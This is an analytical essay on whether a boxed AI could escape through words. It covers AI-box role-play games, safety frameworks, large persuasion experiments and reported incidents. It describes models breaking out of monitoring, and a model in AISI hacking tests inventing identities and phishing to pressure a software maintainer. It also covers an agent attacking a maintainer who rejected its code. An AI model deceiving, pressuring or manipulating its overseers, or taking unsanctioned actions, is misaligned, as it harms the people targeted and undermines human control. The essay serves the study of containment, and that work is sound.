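Yudkowsky and Soares's point about monitoring has held up in part. Anthropic says its use of autonomous agents outgrew its traditional ways of monitoring them, but developers have responded by automating the monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that samples every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

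OpenAI's system examines activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's account of itself. In principle, the model's words should sway it less than they would a monitor that reads prose. Thirty minutes is quick enough to interrupt a day-long test, but too slow to stop someone from acting on a single sentence.

The competitive argument is harder to answer. Schneier calls all attempts at control futile, because most apply in only one country and anybody can run a freely published model without restrictions. His list covers limits on who may use a model, export controls, kill switches and pauses in research, but not sealed tests, which protect people from a developer's own unreleased model whatever other developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused or slowed some of their work since the incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some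 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that "neither is stopping."

### How current rules classify escape and manipulation

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked kinds of risk. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which would include nearly every gatekeeper. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would instead handle it through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

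The framework still covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also listed autonomous replication, in which a model keeps copies of itself running, as a subject for further research. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin gives two reasons, both concerning a system that gets out through software: the break-in at Hugging Face and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra was the first model at that level.

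Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. This is the risk that someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The company classifies it as misuse, so the manipulator it has in mind is a person using a model. A separate part of the framework covers misaligned models that might undermine human control.

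The European Union published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four specific risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists deception as a possible source. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers".

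| Document | Technical escape | Manipulation | A model that talks its own operators into releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Cybersecurity, with autonomous replication under research | Outside the framework | Not assessed as persuasion |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Misalignment | Misuse | Only as a threat to human control |
| EU code (2025) | Loss of control | A separate risk | Could fall under either risk |

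None of the three treats influence through words as a loss of containment in itself. The EU code comes closest, since an executive who decides whether to release a model is plausibly a high-stakes decision-maker, and a deceived executive may no longer be directing the model. But the code lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks, and a developer could assess the first by studying voters and the second by studying sandboxes, without asking whether the model could manipulate the developer's own staff.

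The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. Under the EU code, a model's weights leaving the company counts as a serious incident, whether a thief takes them or the model sends them. If the model persuades an engineer to change a setting, the company has to report it only if serious harm follows. In the United States, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects the government's new reporting mandate to incidents in which Claude acted on government systems. Those incidents were also mostly technical.

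Alice's drug would probably fall outside both of the EU's categories. Nobody manipulated her, and her operators could still switch the model off.

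## What the AI-box role-play experiments show

In 2002, Yudkowsky began a role-play between two people that is the nearest thing to a test of whether an AI could talk a gatekeeper into opening its box.

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a futurist mailing list, describes the argument that led to the experiments. One person proposes keeping an AI in a box, and another replies that the AI would simply persuade its programmers to let it out. The first person can't imagine any words that would work, since "I can always just say no." The second then offers to play the AI and to pay the first $10 if the AI is still in the box at the end.

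A single game can count against a person's claim that they would never let the AI out. In one of several follow-ups titled *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky said the point was to show that people who make this claim are wrong. Measuring how often gatekeepers give in would take a different kind of study.

### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote a protocol after the first two games. Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarizes the rules:

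- The players type to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking for that long.
- The AI player may lie, manipulate and make threats within the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being irrational or dropping out of character.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.

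Neither player may reveal their conversation unless both agree. The gatekeeper announces the result, so an AI player can't fake a win without the gatekeeper's help.

These rules favor the gatekeeper, as Yudkowsky intended. When the researcher Anders Sandberg considered trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance. He wrote that in the experiment, it would have been "a fair answer to the question" if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance.

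### The games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both let him out. Yudkowsky said the second game took about four hours, rather than the two sometimes reported, because McFadzean kept listening after he was free to stop.

Accounts differ on who put up the money. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper if he failed to get out, and Colin Hales, another list member, seems to have understood it that way when he wrote of a reason to "take your $20". But according to a footnote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky bet "their $20 against my $0", and the gatekeeper paid. The footnote may confuse the McFadzean game with later ones, in which gatekeepers did put up the money. The 2002 messages are better evidence because they date from the time of the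 game. In both versions, letting the AI out left the gatekeeper $20 worse off than refusing.

In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has never explained how he won, beyond saying that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he did it "the hard way".

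Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. This fits the idea that gatekeepers hold out better when more money is at stake, but five games are too few to show it. If the stakes made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still win both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

Other people have also played the AI, including Justin Corwin. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, a page from a forum where many AI safety researchers write, lists 26 of his games. He approached his gatekeepers himself, set no time limit and often got out.

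A forum member called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and tried again that September. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports holding out as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and then getting out as the AI against SoundLogic. Many people then offered money to play, and Tuxedage raised the price to $300 a game, plus $450 for a win. Tuxedage played the next games to test whether the win as the AI had come from skill or luck, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The two highest bidders became the gatekeepers, and Tuxedage lost to both.

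Datawitch, the gatekeeper who wrote the summary of the rules, played more recently against a housemate called Ra, with no money at stake. Datawitch had told Ra that losing was impossible, but gave in after about four hours, too exhausted to leave the desk.

| Person playing the AI | Games | Releases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, by 2008 | 3 | 1 | Larger stakes |
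| Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all | No time limit |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 | Paid to play in at least three |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | Against Tuxedage |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | No money, between housemates |

Without Corwin's games, the table shows five releases in eleven games. The list is incomplete, and the fraction is weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in.

### A gatekeeper can accept the blueprint and still win

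Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper loses only by deliberately deciding to release the AI. If the AI player offers a blueprint for a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, the gatekeeper can accept it and keep the box closed without losing, even though a real AI could have designed that machine to get itself out.

One player who lost as the AI reported that the AI had still gained access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones. It had also got tiny robots released into the atmosphere. Under the definition of escape by influence, each of these may count as an escape.

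The game therefore tests whether words can make a guard open the box, which is a narrower claim than that output alone is enough for escape. It does not test the usefulness argument, in which Alice follows the AI's instructions and never considers releasing it. In the game, Alice could make the drug, refuse to release the AI and still collect her $20.

The narrow rule suited the original dispute, which was about whether a person can always say no. If tricks had counted, the sceptics could have said they would be more careful. Yudkowsky suggested that an ordinary role-playing game should let the AI win by planting a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden purpose. He also sketched a variant in which a third person reads the chat and decides whether the AI has done this.

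That variant would be hard to judge. The person playing the AI can't design a molecular machine, so the blueprint exists only in the story. The judge would have to decide whether a gatekeeper would have noticed a flaw in a document that nobody has written. Testing this would require real designs with hidden flaws, and people who try to find them.

The rule also means the two sides' wins are not equally good evidence. A release is some evidence that a guard can fail. A gatekeeper's win shows only that one person refused to say "you are out", and the AI may still have got everything it needed during the conversation.

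### How much the releases prove

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even so, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a report in which the think tank RAND revisits containment, suggests that the games helped convince early AI safety researchers that containing a superintelligence was a dead end. A handful of private conversations would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

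The secrecy bothers critics most. Yudkowsky defended it in 2002 by saying that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they "wouldn't have been convinced by that." This is a fair point, because an AI player tailors arguments to a particular gatekeeper and would have tried different ones on the reader. Datawitch gives two other reasons, that the conversation included things Datawitch wouldn't want online and that it would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it.

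Fraud seems unlikely, though some people suspect it. Many people have reported losing, and most of them had little to gain. A third person also read the logs of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, a scientist asked why anyone should believe the games took place at all. Another member, Arenamontanus, knew some of the people involved and vouched for their sincerity, but thought somebody should run the experiment properly and publish it.

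The more serious problem is that secrecy hides why the gatekeepers gave in. Some may have wanted the world to take AI risk seriously and decided that a release would help. Others may have been moved by an argument that works only because the AI isn't real. The rules allow a win of either kind, but it would be weak evidence about a real box. A reader of Datawitch's account proposed that someone both players trust should read the log and publicly answer a few questions about why the gatekeeper gave in. This would reduce the guesswork while protecting the players' privacy. Anyone training to guard a real system would also want to study the games that gatekeepers lost, and secrecy prevents that.

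People doubted from the start how hard the gatekeepers tried. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, asked in 2002 what the first two gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time. A gatekeeper who had released him later wrote that they had gone in curious about his methods and intending to be indifferent to the stakes. They doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

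The most important difference between the role-play and a real box is that letting a person out of an imaginary box harms nobody. A real gatekeeper might believe that release would kill millions of people, including the gatekeeper's own family. Datawitch replies that the AI player also has large handicaps, since a real superintelligence would be far more capable than Ra and could keep talking every day for years. Both points are right, but nobody knows how large either effect is, so we can't assume they cancel out. If a gatekeeper gives in because nothing is at stake, the result doesn't apply to a real box, even if the AI player was at a disadvantage.

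The releases are more surprising because a gatekeeper can always win by saying no. In Yudkowsky's version, the gatekeeper could type "no" every few minutes while reading something else. Tuxedage thought this was against the spirit of the game and banned it, along with multitasking, so the win against SoundLogic came under rules more favorable to the AI. Even so, Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and called their losses a "statistical anomaly".

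The releases are evidence that people are overconfident when they predict how they will behave under pressure. Yudkowsky explains that when people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, someone else may still find one. Datawitch, for example, was certain of winning and free to refuse throughout, but still released the AI. One such case can't show that most people would give in, but it does show that feeling certain is poor protection.

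When asked afterwards, SoundLogic no longer stood by the release, and described something like a "let the AI out of the box phase" that had lasted quite a while. With a real AI, changing one's mind the next day could be too late. But SoundLogic would probably have refused if the release had needed a second decision a week later. This favors cooling-off periods, which the game doesn't include.

### Who guards the box

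The people who volunteer for these games are unusual. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that people who enjoy strange scenarios about AI, and who pride themselves on changing their minds when they hear a good argument, make poor guards. It recommends prison guards or spies instead. It notes that Yudkowsky talked his way out in about half of his role-plays, but would have little hope of persuading a prison guard to free him within a few hours.

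A commenter answered that prisoners have little to offer, and that guards who free them will almost certainly get caught. A superintelligence, by contrast, might offer a cure for the gatekeeper's dying child. Another commenter replied that someone who releases a dangerous AI might also face arrest, and that the game omits this risk because the AI player can invent a story without it.

How the volunteers were selected matters less if they resemble the people who would do the job. AI companies usually have their own staff decide whether a model is ready for release, and those staff know a lot about AI and tend to take arguments about it seriously. One reader of Datawitch's post made a similar comparison, noting that people at these companies read a model's output before approving the model for contact with the world. The reader thought many of them were overconfident about how well they would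 resist persuasion.

Prisons also rely on more than the character of one guard. In the role-playing forum, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners must argue for their release and very few get it. Convincing an institution can be much harder than convincing a person, because the institution can punish disloyal guards and have other people check their decisions. Other members suggested that whoever talks to the AI shouldn't have the keys, which would be held by people who never talk to it. A prison therapist similarly talks to inmates but can't unlock their cells.

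If each gatekeeper had an even chance of giving in, and three had to agree independently, the AI would get out one time in eight. The chance would be higher if the same argument worked on all three, or if the first to give in helped persuade the others. Nobody seems to have played enough games against a group to measure this. Arenamontanus also saw that keeping the keys elsewhere has a limit, because someone who can't open the box can still run a program the AI has written or build something from its blueprint.

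### Unreported games and unplayed bets

A gatekeeper who expects to win, and does, has little reason to write about it. At least two readers of Datawitch's account said they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such results usually go unreported. If so, the AI wins less often than the published record suggests.

Betting could provide better evidence. One reader offered to play the gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, with a referee both accepted. An AI player who cared only about the money should accept if their chance of getting out was better than one in eleven. Most claims about the game imply a higher chance, so a series of such bets would help test them, even with the transcripts kept secret. But a refusal wouldn't settle much, because few people want to risk $1,000 on hours of unpleasant conversation.

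To study this properly, researchers would also need to recruit gatekeepers who hadn't volunteered for this particular game, assign them to AI players at random and report every result. Controlled studies of persuasion, such as Hackenburg and colleagues', already use random assignment, but their participants don't act as gatekeepers.

### Language models in the game

A language model could now play the AI instead of a human. Researchers could then run thousands of games with the same opponent and publish the transcripts without embarrassing a human in that role. But no study with reliable numbers seems to have tested a current boxed model against a committed human gatekeeper.

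The closest work replaces the human gatekeeper with a language model as well. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studies persuasion between language models in settings with a social hierarchy. This can help researchers understand how groups of models behave, but one model giving in to another is weak evidence about whether a person would.

Another difficulty is that a model trained on the internet has probably read most of the two decades of discussion of the game, so it is unlikely to be an unsuspecting gatekeeper. In an informal attempt from October 2025, Claude was to play a safety researcher who didn't know that the AI wanted to get out. Claude noted in its first written reasoning that it was in a recreation of the AI-box experiment and that its character wasn't supposed to know what the AI wanted.

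## How far text from language models moves people

Researchers have studied persuasion by language models far more carefully than anyone has studied the AI-box game, using control groups, random assignment and thousands of participants. But most of these experiments measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion on a political question, and changing an opinion is much easier than getting a guard to release a dangerous machine.

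### Nine minutes of conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

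The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Much of this probably comes from just reading an argument. A fixed 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by about 6 points, and talking with the same model added about 3 more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Conversations of just three to five rounds changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI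 would try to persuade them, so this knowledge did not prevent the effect.

### Debaters, fundraisers and a slower AI

The 2026 contest in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers used the same kind of 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues measured these average effects:

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
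| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to a human pace | about 10 |
| AI at full speed | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but they still lost. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

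The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly 51 words per message and delayed its replies by 92 seconds, as if a debater were typing, it did no better than the coached debaters. Messages that short are also poorly suited to delivering a drug recipe. But narrowing the channel in this way, though it removed the AI's advantage over the best humans, left more than two-thirds of its persuasive effect.

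The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters a great deal in an election campaign, but less when the reader has to make only one decision and can make it during the conversation.

### Information, training and personal details

Models persuade best when they give people a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models only to be as persuasive as they could, and told others to use a particular technique, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

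This fits the result with the slowed AI, which made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The researchers don't know why the number matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might more often include the claim that convinces a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Training a system to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained heavily gained only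 about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect.

The manipulation argument depends on a system being able to search for the text that will move its reader. The reward model is a modest version of that search, and it shows that someone with limited computing power can build one. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them.

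Evidence is mixed for the common fear that an AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each reader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans in 64.4 percent of comparisons that weren't ties. Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* reported that GPT-4 did no better than the humans without the details.

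(Gizmodo also wrote that GPT-4 with personal details was "64.4% more persuasive", which misreads the figure. Winning 64.4 percent of the time means odds of about 1.8 to 1, whatever the size of each win. The study's margin of error runs from about 56 to 72 percent.)

The *Science* experiments were far larger, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. They tried three methods, including a reward model trained on personal data, and none added more than a point. Their result is the better guide to political arguments with strangers, but it's less informative about a gatekeeper who talks to the same system for weeks, because a person's reactions reveal much more than a list of demographic facts.

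### Persuasion and accuracy

Another AI system judged 81 percent of all the models' claims in the *Science* experiments accurate, and human fact-checkers rated samples of the claims similarly. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent.

Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. Such a system made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

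The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of having to produce many supporting facts, because a model apparently runs out of true ones. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a model to make things up. It made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. A gatekeeper therefore shouldn't treat their sense that a model is honest as evidence that its claims are true.

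Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when the chatbots supported right-wing positions. A model can mislead people in a consistent direction even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of its own.

### From opinions to actions

To let a model out of its box, a person has to act, and people can change their minds without acting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation with a model could lead people to act. Their participants were 14,779 adults in the UK. After talking with a model for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the welfare of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website and agree to receive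 updates.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that had talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

The conversation had less effect on other actions. People donated about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks, though this result depended partly on a single petition about child poverty. Clicks are hard to compare with signatures, but the results give no reason to expect that people can be persuaded to take demanding actions as easily as small ones.

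Changing opinions and changing actions seem to be separate skills. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on support for the petition was essentially uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (0.05). The second experiment compared eight persuasive strategies and again found no significant correlation. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies added 23.7.

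Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This suggests that the gatekeeper most at risk is one who already half believes the AI deserves to be free and needs only a push to act, not a new argument. Operators could screen gatekeepers for sympathy before hiring them and keep checking afterward, since the AI may create sympathy in one long conversation and exploit it in a later one.

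The results for donations were similar. In the contest with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. People give up very little by signing a petition or donating part of £1, so neither result tests the sceptics' prediction about acts against one's own interest.

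### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and file uploads, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

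| | Shift, in standard deviations | Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page. Those who did see it also changed their views little. The relevant sentences usually totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. The effect did not grow noticeably over the weeks.

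Participants in that group were also slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company or model that argued harder would probably have more influence and get caught sooner.

This is reassuring about a system that tries to nudge millions of users towards an opinion. It's less relevant to a gatekeeper, who has to listen, or to Alice, who has already asked for the recipe for a drug. A system that hides an effect in that drug doesn't have to find a way to bring up the subject.

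### Warnings

A gatekeeper knows that the system may try to manipulate them, and this knowledge helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of the 3,208 American participants saw a short notice before talking with an AI. It said that language models can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. People without the notice moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position. The notice cut the shift by 48 percent, which would leave a little over 4 points. Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no clear additional protection.

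*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from about 13 points to 6.3, when people learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Learning only that they were talking to an AI made no difference. Training may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people were less likely to be persuaded by AI after spending about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Their scores for trust in AI and knowledge of it didn't explain the effect.

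Gatekeepers would get far more preparation than a paragraph of text, so these results probably understate what a warning can do, but the warned participants still moved. The petition experiments also don't show how much a warning would reduce actions, because the models were told to hide that they were trying to persuade.

### Words aimed at a software maintainer

During the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, a model pressured a software maintainer, whose role includes keeping malicious code out of the software. Many software projects let strangers propose code changes, and the maintainer decides which ones to accept. If a maintainer accepts malicious code, it can spread to everyone who installs the software, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

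AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its test by attacking a real project. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the institute's technical paper, writes that the model opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented online identities to try to win over the project's maintainer. The Record reports that no human had told it to do this, and that it also sent phishing emails to real developers.

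iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. But Socket's *UK Cyber Test* quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen unprompted "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person.

When the institute disclosed the incident in August, it didn't know whether the model had understood that the people were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's October assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

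This is good evidence that a model may choose to deceive a guard to complete an ordinary assigned task, without any lasting goal of being free, although the model may have taken the guard to be part of the test. It's much weaker evidence about whether such deception works. One maintainer rejected one piece of code, and maintainers often reject code from strangers. The model also needed internet access to reach the maintainer. A boxed system already has its gatekeeper's attention, but it can't open accounts to pose as several people.

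### The dispute with Scott Shambaugh

In an earlier case, from February 2026, an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. The account then put pressure on him by replying with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026). The post also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

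Shambaugh's account confirms the attack, but it's unclear how much a human steered the agent. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and warns that people have exaggerated the independence of others like it. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) also uses the word "allegedly". The case shows that a maintainer who says no may face a public attack in an AI's name, but it doesn't show that an AI planned the attack to change his mind.

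The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and quoted things Shambaugh had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes, and that it had made up plausible ones because his blog blocks such programs and it couldn't read the site. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article. This bears more directly on the usefulness argument, since the quotes were published because someone found them useful, without a chatbot having to persuade an editor.

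### Between ten points and an open box

An average shift in opinion can hide how far an individual gatekeeper would move, which matters most. An average of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one person in ten moved by a hundred and the rest not at all. A firm gatekeeper would stay firm in the first case, but one gatekeeper in ten would change sides completely in the second. The real pattern is probably in between, with a few very susceptible people, perhaps including some of those who go on to spread a model's persona to others.

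The petition results avoid this problem, since a person either signs or doesn't. But signing takes a minute, most people think it's harmless, and those who signed because of the conversation mostly agreed with the cause already. A gatekeeper has instructions to refuse, expects manipulation and may believe release would be a catastrophe. The role-plays did produce complete releases, but only of imaginary AIs. In none of these experiments did a capable model actually talk with a gatekeeper who had been warned, was committed to refusing, and believed the requested act was dangerous.

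The trend supports two quite different forecasts. The more worrying one is that models are quickly getting better at a kind of persuasion people didn't evolve to resist. GPT-4 needed personal details to beat ordinary debaters, and newer models have beaten champions. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to gain as much from size alone. They also found that a fairly crude search for persuasive replies worked. A superintelligence would search much better, and could practice on far more people before it met its gatekeeper.

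The calmer forecast is that models won't become much more persuasive. They persuade people better than humans do mainly by writing more facts per minute, and a person can read only so many. At a human pace, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good human. The gains from size are also small. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 1.6 points, raising the effect from 10.6 points to 50 would take about 25 such increases, which is more computing than anyone could build.

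Better search may run into the same kind of limit. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve and the system can judge each one perfectly. The best of 12 replies would then be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Considering about 80,000 times as many replies would only triple the benefit. On these assumptions, the 2.3 points that the reward model added would become about 7.

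Yudkowsky would reject the bell curve. His air conditioner example is about methods that people wouldn't recognize as methods, and a few texts that work by such methods could move people far more than anything in a sample of ordinary replies. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measure familiar kinds of arguments from models that no one thinks are superintelligent. They do suggest that current models aren't finding such texts, even when they have personal data and are trained to persuade. A more capable system could find them only if they exist, and a curve fitted to today's models doesn't show whether they do.

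## Whether people can judge an output before acting on it

If people could reliably tell a harmful answer from a good one, unrestricted text would not be an escape. They could read a boxed system's answers, use the good ones and discard the rest, and its skill at persuasion would hardly matter. Whether they can do this depends on what they asked for, how much time they have and whether the system is deceptive.

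### Four claims about checking

In items 28 to 31 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people can't do this with a system much smarter than they are:

- Item 28: The system searches through options that people would never think of, so they can't retrace its search or foresee everything its output will lead to.
- Item 29: An output has its effects only after passing through the real world, which people understand only in part. Inspecting the output won't tell them whether the effects will be good.
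- Item 30: A plan that people couldn't have made themselves relies on facts they don't know. If they could foresee everything an AI's plan would do, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field.
- Item 31: A system that understands its situation can choose what it shows people, so they can't learn from its behavior what it wants to hide, including how smart it is.

Item 29 applies even to a system with no goals, and to advice from other people. People usually cope by trying advice on a small scale before relying on it.

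People can sometimes easily check an answer that would have been hard to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check 89 × 97 in a minute. The suggestion in Item 30 that people hardly need an answer whose effects they can fully foresee is therefore too strong as a claim about answers in general. But the check only shows that the factors are correct, not what will happen when someone uses them. If they unlocked somebody's secret messages, multiplying them wouldn't show whether the reader ought to have them.

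Yudkowsky himself concludes only that people can't check a "pivotal" output and then safely use it. By "pivotal" he means powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His conclusion allows for many less powerful outputs that are both useful and checkable.

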